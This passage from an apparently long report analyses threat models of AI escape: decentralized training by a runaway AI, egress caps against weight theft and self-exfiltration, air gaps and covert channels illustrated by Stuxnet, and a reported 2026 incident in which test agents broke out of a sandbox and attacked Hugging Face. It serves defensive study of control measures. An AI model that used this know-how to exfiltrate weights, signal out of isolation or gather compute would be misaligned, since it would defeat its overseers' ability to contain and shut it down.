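Google's Decoupled DiLoCo, published in April 2026, removes that requirement. Each site, or each group of chips within a site, is a "learner" with its own copy of the model. Learners exchange updates only through a central synchronizer, which runs on ordinary processors, merges the fragments they send and sends back the result. In CAP theorem terms, the design gives up consistency to gain availability.

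The synchronizer needs contributions from only a minimum number of learners, the quorum, before it merges a fragment, and in most of the experiments the quorum was one. The synchronizer gives more weight to learners that have processed more text since their last update. A learner that stalls misses some merges but keeps its copy of the model, and it catches up when it returns.

A quorum of one could mean that the synchronizer hears from only one learner at a time, which makes each merge less useful. Douillard and colleagues therefore added a grace window. Since the learners keep training while a fragment travels, the synchronizer often has time to spare:

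spare time = τ × step time − (time to reach the quorum + time to merge and send)

Here τ is the number of steps the exchange may take, which was two in the experiments. If a step takes five seconds, the exchange has ten seconds. If reaching the quorum takes one second and merging and sending take three, six seconds are left. The synchronizer can use part of that time to wait for slower learners without delaying any learner.

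In a test with two generations of Google's TPU chips, the system did useful work only 84% of the time when the synchronizer waited for all eight learners. Waiting for only one raised this to 100%, but the model's average score on image tasks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace window brought the score back to 37.0 and kept the chips fully busy.

This makes cutting cables less effective than it was against the ten agents that needed a majority before each action. If investigators disconnected one of eight learners, the other seven would continue. The synchronizer is a more promising target, because without it the learners could only train separately and would drift apart. But it needs no special hardware and regularly saves its state, so an operator with a copy of that state could restart it elsewhere.

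Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues show that training can also work without a central synchronizer. In one version of their method, random pairs of machines average their weights, and a failed exchange only makes the copies match less closely. They tested models with up to about a billion parameters, and the results were comparable or nearly identical to DiLoCo's.

### How much bandwidth it needs

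Douillard and colleagues calculated the bandwidth, in gigabits per second, needed to keep chips computing 95% of the time while training a 5-billion-parameter model.

| Sites and time per step | Ordinary training | Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 bits | Decoupled DiLoCo, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sites, 1 second | 113 | 1.9 | 0.49 |
| 2 sites, 5 seconds | 23 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 8 sites, 1 second | 198 | 3.3 | 0.84 |
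| 8 sites, 5 seconds | 40 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Eight sites need 1.75 times as much bandwidth as two because of how they pass partial averages around a ring. Longer steps leave more time to send data. In the last row, 170 megabits per second is enough, and many offices and some homes can upload at that speed.

Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), highlights the difference between bandwidths of 198 and 0.84 gigabits per second. Four-bit compression accounts for a factor of about four of that difference and seems to do little harm. In a test with a 2-billion-parameter model, compressing to four bits raised the error by 0.09%, but compressing to two bits raised it by 32%.

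The team also ran a real test, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners in four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training went about as fast as with all the learners in one data centre. Ordinary training over the same distances was more than ten to twenty times slower. Douillard and colleagues call this comparison "somewhat contrived", because a company planning ordinary long-distance training would reserve much more bandwidth. The comparison is fairer for a runaway AI, which would have to use whatever connections its machines already had.

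Spreading the learners over several continents would probably change little. A longer route adds at most a few tenths of a second, and the exchange has two steps in which to finish. It matters more that every learner in the test was a group of specialised chips in a Google data centre, under one owner's control.

The models were about as good as conventionally trained ones. At 9 billion parameters, the largest size in this comparison, they averaged 68.0 on text tasks, against 67.8 for conventional training, and 55.3 on image tasks, against 56.2.

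Decoupled DiLoCo also copes well with unreliable machines. Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, so one fails about every 26 seconds. The system still did useful work 88% of the time. Ordinary training did useful work 58% of the time if it carried on with fewer chips after a failure, and 27% if it stopped whenever a chip failed. The announcement uses the 27% figure for its comparison.

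Machines can also join during a run. In another experiment, the number of learners repeatedly rose from four to as many as 16 and fell again, as might happen if spare chips were available only at night. Training took 62% as long as with four learners throughout. This method would suit an AI that kept gaining and losing computers. Each new learner must first download the weights and the optimizer's records, which together contain about three times as many numbers as the model has parameters. For a model with 12 billion parameters, at two bytes per number, the download is 72 GB and takes about ten minutes over a 1-gigabit link.

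### How bad can the connection get?

Telecommunications companies design long-distance fibre links to deliver data without errors 99.999% of the time, which allows about five minutes of failure a year. In *A Link Budget for Learning* (November 2026), Reddy tested whether training needs such reliability by simulating four sites that send DiLoCo updates to a hub over fibre and measuring how much worse the trained model became.

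With five bits per number, the final error rose by about 0.4%. It rose by 1.8% with four bits and 5.2% with three. Sending five bits instead of 16 let a 1,000 km link carry three times as many updates. When the sites missed 2% of the rounds, equivalent to 29 minutes a day without a connection, the error rose by 0.8%, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Missing about a fifth to a quarter of the rounds raised the error by about 7% if the outages were short and 16% if they were long.

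These results come from a model with only 22,000 parameters, so they are weak evidence of a large model's exact requirements. Reddy also trained a language model with 70 million parameters and found that even one bit per number was enough early on. But that was a single run, stopped long before training was complete, and one bit failed when the 22,000-parameter model was trained to completion. Google's compression test is better evidence for language models, and it also supports about four bits.

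Some of the data must still arrive intact. To save space, Reddy's format stores one scale for each group of 32 numbers, so a wrong scale distorts the whole group. One error per million scale bits ruined the language model's training. Computers on the internet routinely check for damaged data and resend it, so such errors would rarely hinder a runaway AI.

The simulation suggests that brief interruptions do little harm to a training run. To do serious harm, a defender would have to keep the connection down much of the time, or permanently.

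### The latency limit on very large runs

Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* makes the best-known argument for a hard limit. When a huge number of GPUs train a model together, each GPU's share of the work shrinks as more are added, until moving data takes longer than computing with it. Epoch estimates that a three-month run becomes inefficient beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations.

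Far above that lies a "latency wall". The calculation assumes that GPUs split each layer of the model among themselves and must exchange results after every matrix multiplication:

1. A model with N parameters trains on 20 × N tokens. With batches of B tokens, this takes 20 × N / B steps.
2. Each layer has two matrix multiplications, and every step passes through the layers once forwards and once backwards. A step therefore takes at least 4 × layers × latency.
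3. All the steps have to fit into the training time, so

N ≤ training time × B / (80 × layers × latency).

If training lasts three months, with batches of 4 million tokens, 120 layers and a latency of 9 microseconds, the model can have at most about 400 trillion parameters. Training a model that large would take about 2 × 10³¹ operations.

Nine microseconds is a delay between neighbouring machines. If the GPUs were on different continents, with a one-way delay of 100 milliseconds, the same formula would limit the model to about 33 billion parameters, even with unlimited bandwidth.

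DiLoCo avoids this limit by keeping those exchanges inside each site. Every site then needs enough closely connected chips to hold the whole model. For a model with 122 billion parameters, the weights and the optimizer's records take up about 730 GB at two bytes per number. Holding them takes at least ten GPUs with 80 GB each, before counting gradients and intermediate results.

This too has a partial workaround. The company Pluralis has trained models with about 8 billion parameters by giving each participant only some of the layers and compressing the data passed between them by a factor of up to 100. The method suits larger models better, because computation grows faster than communication as layers get wider. Nobody has yet demonstrated the method at the scale of leading models.

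A different rule for choosing batch sizes, which other researchers published in 2024, would raise Epoch's limit for efficient training from 2 × 10²⁸ to about 3 × 10³⁰ operations. A runaway AI would run out of GPUs long before it reached either limit.

### The gap in computing power

Epoch AI reported in December 2025 that the largest training runs by independent participants over the internet had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ operations, about a thousandth of its estimate for the largest models of the time. A 2026 report describes a 72-billion-parameter model that Covenant AI trained over the internet. A model of that size would need about 6 × 10²³ operations if trained on 20 tokens per parameter, which is the top of Epoch's range.

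The size of the gap now depends on which leading model is used for comparison. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), as quoted in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A reply to the latter notes that the largest ones may have used more. Another LessWrong post, *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, estimates 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations for what is probably Claude Mythos 5.

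Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, helps show what these numbers mean in hardware. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. The run takes about three months on 792 GPUs, in 11 systems of 72, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026).

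| Training run or limit | Operations |
|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 10 billion parameters, trained over the internet | 6 × 10²² |
| Largest internet run in Epoch AI's 2025 count | 6 × 10²³ |
| Marin, 792 GPUs for about three months | 2.7 × 10²⁴ |
| Most Claude models released in 2026 | up to 10²⁶ |
| Outside estimate for one of the largest 2026 models | 1.3 × 10²⁷ |
| Epoch AI's original limit for efficient training | 2 × 10²⁸ |
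| Epoch AI's latency wall | 2 × 10³¹ |

Leading models thus use between 170 and 2,200 times as much computing as the largest internet run in Epoch's count. The gap may have narrowed since then, because the computing used in internet training had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for leading models. If internet training kept up that pace through 2026, the largest run would now use around 10²⁵ operations.

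Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't stop this growth soon but doubts that such projects can gather enough computers to catch up this decade. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have supplied about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days. The equipment behind Bitcoin is worth about $30 billion, enough to build a site for a leading training run. But people joined Folding@home to help and Bitcoin to earn money, while a runaway AI would have to deceive people, pay them or steal from them.

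Companies don't have this problem. In *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, Epoch AI describes a single training run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, using 10 gigawatts in total. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first. Distance is therefore a much smaller obstacle for a company that owns data centres than for an escaped AI.

### What a runaway AI could train

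Improving an existing model is the most realistic option. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Much of the work is running the model, which separate machines can do without communicating with each other. They download new weights from time to time and send back text. They can use weights that are two to five updates old, so they don't have to wait for each download.

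The company Prime Intellect did this with INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, using more than 800 machines or groups of machines over the internet. The machines that made the attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the weights. At two bytes per parameter, a new set of weights is 64 GB, which takes about nine minutes to download at 1 gigabit per second. A runaway AI with one good cluster and many scattered GPUs could train an open-weight model this way, for example to make fewer programming errors.

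It could probably also train a small model from scratch, but it would gain little, because anyone can download far better models for free. Training INTELLECT-1 took only as much computing as about 20 GPUs can do in three months, if each sustains 400 trillion operations per second. Epoch AI rates the model as roughly equal to a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters from about the same time.

Household devices cannot replace GPUs for this kind of training. Anthropic considers the two million hijacked devices in the Kimwolf botnet equal to about 40 data-centre GPUs. Even if nothing were lost to communication or failures, they could do only about 10²³ operations in three months, roughly an eight-hundredth of 10²⁶. Each device also has too little memory for a useful model.

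Training a new leading model still needs large, well-connected sites. At the same speed per GPU, 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 32,000 GPUs for three months. Epoch AI's rough extrapolation suggests the AI would need at least five times as many GPUs if they were spread over thousands of small servers. Few such servers could hold the model, and all their owners would have to overlook GPUs running at full load for months. A few large sites would be easier to use, but investigators could look for their power consumption.

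How long this protection lasts depends on how much computing a dangerous model needs. BackslashN worries that if leading models take only 10²⁶ operations, agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters may soon miss dangerous training runs. Training runs over the internet have so far used far fewer operations than that. But if better methods cut the requirement to a hundredth, about 320 GPUs in one place could train an equally capable model in three months. Marin already uses more than twice that many GPUs.

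## Limits on outgoing data: how bandwidth protects model weights

Stealing the weights of a leading closed model takes far less computing power than training one. The thief could be a criminal, a spy or the model itself, running as an agent inside the company. In each case, the weights normally have to leave through the developer's network, where a limit on outgoing data can slow the theft.

### Small answers, large files

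The method relies on a difference in size. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so a model writing 100 tokens per second sends its customer about 400 bytes per second. At that rate, a terabyte of weights would need 79 years to leave. A developer with a moderate number of customers can therefore choose a cap that none of them notices but that makes copying the weights very slow:

copying time ≈ file size ÷ (cap − legitimate traffic)

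### Anthropic's bandwidth controls

In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic announced limits on outgoing data, which it calls egress bandwidth controls. They are part of its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, a set of stricter protections for models that might help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests someone is removing a model. Anthropic called the controls "preliminary" and expected the limits to eventually become low enough that "exfiltrating model weights before being detected is very difficult", even for an attacker who had already taken over much of its network.

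Many of the standard's other security measures follow common practice. For example, an employee who needs access to the weights must log in with a physical key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the bandwidth controls as more experimental. To set limits at any level, the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems, which helped it detect and respond to attacks.

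Anthropic designed the standard against human thieves, but a model could also try to copy itself out. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic considered whether Claude Opus 4.6 might do so. It expected to give the model no more access than a single employee has, unless it added further safeguards. It concluded that the bandwidth controls would make the weights harder to remove and make staff more likely to catch an attempt, for instance because they monitor jobs that send out unusual amounts of data. Anthropic rated the odds of detection as high, but acknowledged that none of its measures gives very strong assurance alone and that it hadn't tested its automatic monitors from end to end.

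Anthropic sees limits on outgoing data as a step towards keeping weights behind an air gap. In a May 2026 update to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, the company doubted that such isolation was feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments soon.

### One terabyte under three caps

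Anthropic leaves some details of its current protections out of the public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, so the caps below are only examples. They assume that no other traffic uses the allowance.

| File | 100 megabits per second | 10 megabits per second | 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 119 GB, the model that Palisade's agents copied | 2.6 hours | 26 hours | 11 days |
| 1 TB | 22 hours | 9.3 days | 93 days |
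| 5.6 TB | 5.2 days | 52 days | 1.4 years |

If defenders take 14 days to detect an intruder, the median in Mandiant's 2025 cases, only the lowest of the three caps would protect a one-terabyte model. Defenders who cut the connection within an hour would stop the same transfer before it finished, even at 2 gigabits per second.

Compression makes model weights faster to steal. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) reports that its weights take up about 5.6 TB at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 TB at four. Under the 10-megabit cap, the four-bit version would take 13 days to copy instead of 52. A thief might accept the loss of accuracy, so a developer should base the cap on the smallest version worth stealing.

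Under a fixed cap, legitimate traffic slows a thief by using up part of the allowance. If customers take 4 of the 10 megabits per second, copying a terabyte takes 15 days instead of 9.3. But the developer has to raise the cap as the service grows, which gives a thief more room. The next table assumes that the developer sets the cap 25% above average traffic and that each conversation produces 400 bytes per second.

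| Conversations at once | Legitimate traffic | Unused allowance | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2 megabits per second | 0.8 megabits per second | 116 days |
| 10,000 | 32 megabits per second | 8 megabits per second | 12 days |
| 100,000 | 320 megabits per second | 80 megabits per second | 28 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2 gigabits per second | 800 megabits per second | 2.8 hours |

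With a million conversations, the answers alone add up to a terabyte every 42 minutes. The weights are no longer large compared with that normal traffic, so a cap on total traffic gives little protection. Proving that outgoing text is the model's output would help. Anthropic has built a prototype of what it calls inference verification, which runs on its live service and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. If such checks become reliable, a developer could allow a large volume of answers without allowing the same volume of other data.

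### Which attackers a cap can stop

A cap fails if an attacker can compromise the equipment that enforces it, so its value depends on who is attacking. The usual scale for judging this comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report that Nevo, Karpur and colleagues wrote for RAND, an American research organisation. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it under the same title. The report identifies 38 ways of attacking weights, estimates which kinds of attackers could carry out each one, and defines five security levels.

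According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a company at level 1 can defend itself against amateurs. Level 3 is meant to protect against criminal syndicates and insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the company a priority target. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to turn level 5 into requirements for data centres, assumes attackers whose expertise is "years ahead of the public state of the art".

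Anthropic's 2025 standard is close to level 3 in the attackers it covers. It covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and ordinary insiders, but not states that single out the company or insiders who have regular access to the weights. GovAI, a research centre, explains in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company's 2026 policy presents level 4 as a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that some commitments make sense only if its competitors match them. It kept its existing protections but dropped its promise to pause development if it couldn't put the required ones in place.

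*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic probably falls short of its own security standard, because weights are at most as safe as the cloud companies that host them, and Anthropic probably couldn't withstand corporate spies working at those companies. Anthropic requires its hosting partners to have equivalent security controls, but it still depends on them, because a developer that rents its data centres doesn't control all the equipment between its weights and the outside world.

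The speaker also mentions that some researchers still store weights on their own computers and laptops, where a cap on the data centre's traffic has no effect, but expects this practice to decline.

Bandwidth limits protect knowledge much less well than they protect weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers the techniques and design knowledge that make models better, some of which a person can pass on in a short conversation or learn by glancing at a screen. A thief who learned a company's methods this way would still need the computing power to train a model.

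A cap also doesn't stop someone from misusing a model that stays where it is. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the access lasted several weeks. For about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological information. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of finding out. Nobody took any weights, so an egress limit would not have helped. Anthropic could end the misuse quickly because the model was still on servers it controlled, which is the main advantage of keeping the weights in.

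### Why open-weight models escape the brake

An egress limit controls only the data leaving one network, so it can't contain an open-weight model, whose developer has already published the weights for anyone to download. Some of Palisade's agents downloaded a model from a public website instead of copying one from the attacking machine. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro takes about three hours to download at 1 gigabit per second.

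A developer can't undo the release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute in July 2026, notes that the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor how people use the model, ban users or withdraw it. Refusals were as weak a safeguard here as in Palisade's tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, but the institute's testers got past this by asking again a few times.

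Hardware can still slow the spread of an open-weight model. At 1.4 TB, Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill the memory of 18 GPUs like those in Palisade's experiment. Smaller models need much less memory. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of leading models within a year or less.

### How long the protection matters

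Protecting a closed model's weights is most useful while no open-weight model can match its abilities. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates how long this period lasts by taking an open-weight model's score on a general ability index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached that score. Epoch AI uses its own general index, and AISI measures hacking skills. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some public and some private.

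| Source | What it measured | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | general ability | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | public test tasks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | private test tasks | 8 to 10 months |

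The longer lag on private tasks may mean that public tests overstate the abilities of open-weight models, since developers can prepare for tests they have seen. For a runaway AI, the hacking results are the most relevant. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Its most recent range combines two results for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model it tested, which was 4 months behind on short tasks and nearly 7 months behind in simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI has less confidence in the second result because it comes from fewer tests.

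All these numbers could understate how long the protection matters. Most count from the day a closed model was released, but as Raschka notes, companies may have had equally strong models in private before then, so a thief who took an unreleased model would have a longer lead. Progress also comes in jumps, and AISI warns that its July result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the sudden gains in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

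The lag also limits how much delay is useful. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 around 1 September 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored about the same on the index Raschka used, became available for download on 4 November, 64 days later. Suppose Fable 5.1's weights take up a terabyte and someone began copying them on release day. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, the copy would have finished in early December, a month after anyone could download a comparable model for free. Under a cap of 100 megabits per second, it would have finished the next day, giving the thief a lead of about two months.

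## Stuxnet: what an air gap stops and what it lets through

An air gap sets the limit on outgoing network traffic to zero. Iran relied on one at its Natanz plant, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges enriched uranium. The computers controlling them had no internet connection. Stuxnet, a worm that journalists attribute to the United States and Israel, appears to have reached those computers anyway. Neither government has openly admitted responsibility.

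### How the worm got in

Stuxnet was about 500 kilobytes. It looked for the Windows computers that engineers use to program industrial controllers, changed the controllers' instructions, and hid the change from the operators. A 2011 dossier by the security company Symantec suggests that the attackers first infected a contractor or an insider, that the worm then spread through local networks, and that a removable drive finally carried it to an isolated computer.

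Symantec calls this scenario speculation, but the worm's records support the first part. Every copy carried a log of the computers infected before it. From 3,280 samples, Symantec traced 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) identifies the organisations. Four worked in industrial automation, and the fifth was probably Kalaye Electric, the main manufacturer of Iran's centrifuges. Ralph Langner, a control systems expert quoted in Schneier's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), describes such contractors as "soft targets with legitimate access to ground zero".

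The attackers finished building that version on 22 June 2009, and the first known infection, at a contractor, came 12 hours later. Kaspersky thinks this almost rules out a USB stick, since there was so little time to carry one there. The argument depends on two computer clocks, which Symantec warns may have been wrong. In any case, the infected computer wasn't behind the air gap at Natanz. Press reports describe a Dutch engineer who helped bring the malware into the plant. He died in January 2009, so he could only have brought an earlier version.

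The air gap made the attack harder. The attackers couldn't count on sending commands to the isolated computers, so they had to build everything the sabotage required into the worm. They also needed plans of the plant and a copy of its equipment for testing. Symantec estimates that this took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers.

A runaway AI outside such a plant would have the same problem. A 119 GB model fits on a USB drive, but a computer used to program industrial controllers is unlikely to have a GPU that can run it, so the AI would have to write a small program that could do the job without further help.

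### About 1,000 broken centrifuges

*Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates the damage from reports by international nuclear inspectors. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, 11.5% of the 8,692 it had installed at the peak. Some later accounts put the loss at almost a fifth. Up to 10% of centrifuges of this type broke each year anyway. Losing 1,000 within a few months was unusual, but it doesn't prove sabotage.

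Albright and colleagues consider Stuxnet a reasonable explanation for the broken machines, but they list several doubts. The machines may have contained faulty parts. Nobody could confirm that the plant used the motor equipment the worm looked for. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose during the months in question. Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that hostile software had caused problems, but only for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

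If the 2009 version caused the damage, it took between five and seven months to get from the first contractor to the centrifuges. NotPetya took seven minutes to spread through Maersk's connected network. The air gap therefore gave Iran months to find the worm, but nobody reported it until a Belarusian antivirus company did on 17 June 2010, almost a year after it began spreading.

### From five companies to 155 countries

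Stuxnet spread only through local networks, shared project files and removable drives, which should have kept it close to its targets. But the March 2010 version escaped, infecting the automation company Behpajooh on 23 March and reaching another network on 24 April, which Kaspersky says most likely belonged to Iran's largest steel maker. The steel maker had links to dozens of other firms, and within two or three months the worm was on thousands of computers. By July, this chain of infections had reached companies in Russia and Belarus.

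On 29 September 2010, Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers in more than 155 countries, roughly 60% of them in Iran. If nearly all of these came from the March version, the number doubled about every 11 days on average. Infections by Code Red, which spread over the internet, doubled in under an hour.

Kaspersky, by contrast, found far more infected systems in India (86,000) and Indonesia (34,000) than in Iran, The Register (2010) reported in late September. Those two countries alone exceed Symantec's total for the world. Kaspersky's *Myrtus and Guava* shows how the outbreak moved over the summer. The July numbers for Russia and Kazakhstan can be calculated from the percentage changes it gives.

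| Country | Infected systems, first five days of detection in July 2010 | Infected systems, 20–25 September 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 8,565 | 8,179 |
| Indonesia | 5,148 | 3,052 |
| Iran | 3,062 | 765 |
| Russia | about 280 | 1,138 |
| Kazakhstan | about 74 | 1,340 |

The two companies measured different things. Kaspersky could see only computers that ran its own consumer products, so it missed infections wherever it had few customers. Symantec watched traffic to the worm's command servers, so it missed every computer that couldn't reach them. On 22 August it stopped seeing new infections in Iran, the country that mattered most, probably because Iran had blocked connections to those servers. The block cut off the attackers' commands, but Stuxnet could spread without them.

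### USB drives in all 17 known cases

Stuxnet is the most famous malware to cross an air gap, but there are many others. The Slovak security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 toolkits for attacking isolated networks that were publicly known at the time. All of them used USB drives to carry data across the gap, attacked Windows computers, and did some form of spying. At least one was also built for sabotage.

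In most cases, the attackers first infected an internet-connected computer in the organisation. When somebody plugged a USB drive into that computer, the malware copied itself onto the drive and crossed the gap when that person later used it on an isolated machine. In a few cases, the attackers seem to have had a helper on site.

About half of the tools could only send data out, so the attackers could not change the tools' instructions after deploying them. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands. A round trip across an air gap takes as long as a person needs to carry a drive in and bring it back, which may be days. An agent that has to see the result of each attempt before making the next would progress very slowly.

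The bandwidth across an air gap can still be good. Someone who carries a 119 GB file across once a day moves an average of 11 megabits per second, slightly more than an egress limit of 10 megabits per second would allow. Copying the file onto a drive that writes 100 megabytes per second takes about 20 minutes.

ESET could only count malware that somebody had found and described in public, and several of the tools had been active for years before that happened. Isolated computers don't send security companies the automatic reports that help them discover new malware, so an air gap also hides an attack from outside experts. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a more recent case, in which a hacking group repeatedly attacked a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024.

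Every known attacker has used USB drives to cross the air gap, so a defender can do a lot by controlling them. In its press release on the survey, ESET (2021) recommends disabling the USB ports on isolated computers, or at least cleaning every drive before anyone plugs it in. Disabling the ports makes updates harder, because an isolated system still needs new software from time to time and somebody has to bring it in.

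### Thirty years for a model, a second for a message

Researchers have also sent data across air gaps without a drive, using faint physical signals that a running computer gives off. *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks* (Park, Yoo and colleagues, 2023) compares how long such channels take to send 256 bits, the length of a common type of encryption key. The times range from less than a second to 256 hours.

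The table uses three rates from the survey and, as a round number for a fast channel, 1,000 bits per second.

| Data rate | Message of 100 characters | Program the size of Stuxnet | 119 GB model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 bits per second | 0.8 seconds | 67 minutes | 30 years |
| 10 bits per second | 80 seconds | 4.6 days | 3,000 years |
| 0.5 bits per second | 27 minutes | 93 days | 60,000 years |
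| 8 bits per hour | 4 days | 57 years | 14 million years |

Compression wouldn't change the result for a useful model. A model with 1 billion parameters, compressed to half a gigabyte, could pass through the fastest of these channels in about 46 days, but models that small make too many mistakes to work as agents.

Even the short messages are hard to send. The malware must already be running on the isolated computer, and a receiver must be nearby, usually within a few metres. Park and colleagues say that speed and range often fall well below laboratory values in real conditions. ESET found no publicly documented attack that used such a channel, and advises defenders to deal with USB drives first.

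An isolated AI can send messages more easily through the answers that people read. At 100 tokens per second, the answers carry about three times as much data as the fastest channel in the table, and users may copy some of the text into documents that leave the building. The weights would still take years to leave this way, but a password, a short program or a request to somebody outside would take seconds. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a proposal for monitoring everything that enters and leaves an AI data centre, accepts that stopping every bit is "likely futile". It describes the remaining danger as a system that secretly computes something valuable and then signals the result in very few bits.

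An air gap therefore protects well against a model being transmitted out, but much less well against small messages, software updates and people carrying drives. Someone who wants to release the model can carry it out on a pocket-sized drive, unless guards, disabled ports or locked cabinets prevent that.

### What isolation costs, and who pays for it

*Video Sequence Segmentation Based on K-Means in Air-Gap Data Transmission* notes that isolation "hinders data exchange, which is sometimes needed". A centrifuge plant can manage with little data exchange, but AI companies earn their money by answering customers over the internet. AI agents are also useful largely because they can search the web, install software and work on other machines.

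Suppose a task takes an agent 100 steps of ten seconds each. With an internet connection, the agent finishes in 17 minutes. If ten of those steps each need something from outside, one after the other, and staff carry files across the air gap once a day, the task takes ten days. This delay is why Anthropic has been measuring how much productivity it would lose by isolating its models.

Governments accept the drawbacks of air gaps to protect secret data. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026), in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, recommend air-gapped AI for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. They worry mainly that cloud providers can see everything their customers type. An air gap built to keep data in also makes it harder for the model to get out.

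Microsoft deployed a language model with no internet connection for US intelligence agencies in May 2024. A senior Microsoft executive said it was the first major language model to run fully separated from the internet (Fortune, 2024). Under another 2024 deal, Palantir and Amazon hosted Anthropic's Claude for the Pentagon. Claude was one of the few language models approved for the department's classified networks until Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out, according to Fortune (2026). Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reports that the Pentagon was about to finish replacing Claude and had begun to deploy models tuned for military use.

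A classified network isn't always strictly air-gapped, because it may connect many sites and exchange some data with other networks through guarded gateways. Oracle sells something closer to full isolation, a complete air-gapped cloud where governments can train models and run agents on classified data. The customer's or a partner's staff operate it, with Oracle's engineers on call.

Far more people use connected systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT to its tools for unclassified work (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*).

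A runaway AI inside an isolated cloud would have a large number of well-connected GPUs, which it would struggle to find on the internet. The air gap would keep it from growing beyond the cloud's hardware, though that could be a lot. The model's developer couldn't monitor it or switch it off remotely, as Anthropic could when contractors misused its models. Detecting and stopping it would depend on the local staff and their monitoring.

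The term "air-gapped" is also becoming looser. *Air-Gapped* (Nguyen, 2026), a sponsored paper from the SANS Institute, a security training company, describes newer designs that treat isolation as a goal to reach through several kinds of control rather than as a fixed physical condition. This makes isolated systems easier to use, but where only software blocks the connection, as in many environments for testing AI agents, a flaw in that software can open it.

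## The Hugging Face intrusion of 2026: isolation by software

In July 2026, AI agents got past a software barrier of this kind during a test at OpenAI. They reached the internet, broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face and spent about two and a half days inside its systems. OpenAI calls this the first known unauthorised attack by a group of automated agents. By early August, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had reported that agents in their own tests had also attacked real organisations.

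### Filtered, closed and open connections

Unlike an air gap, a filtered connection lets some traffic through, using software to block the rest. An open connection lets a machine contact anything on the internet.

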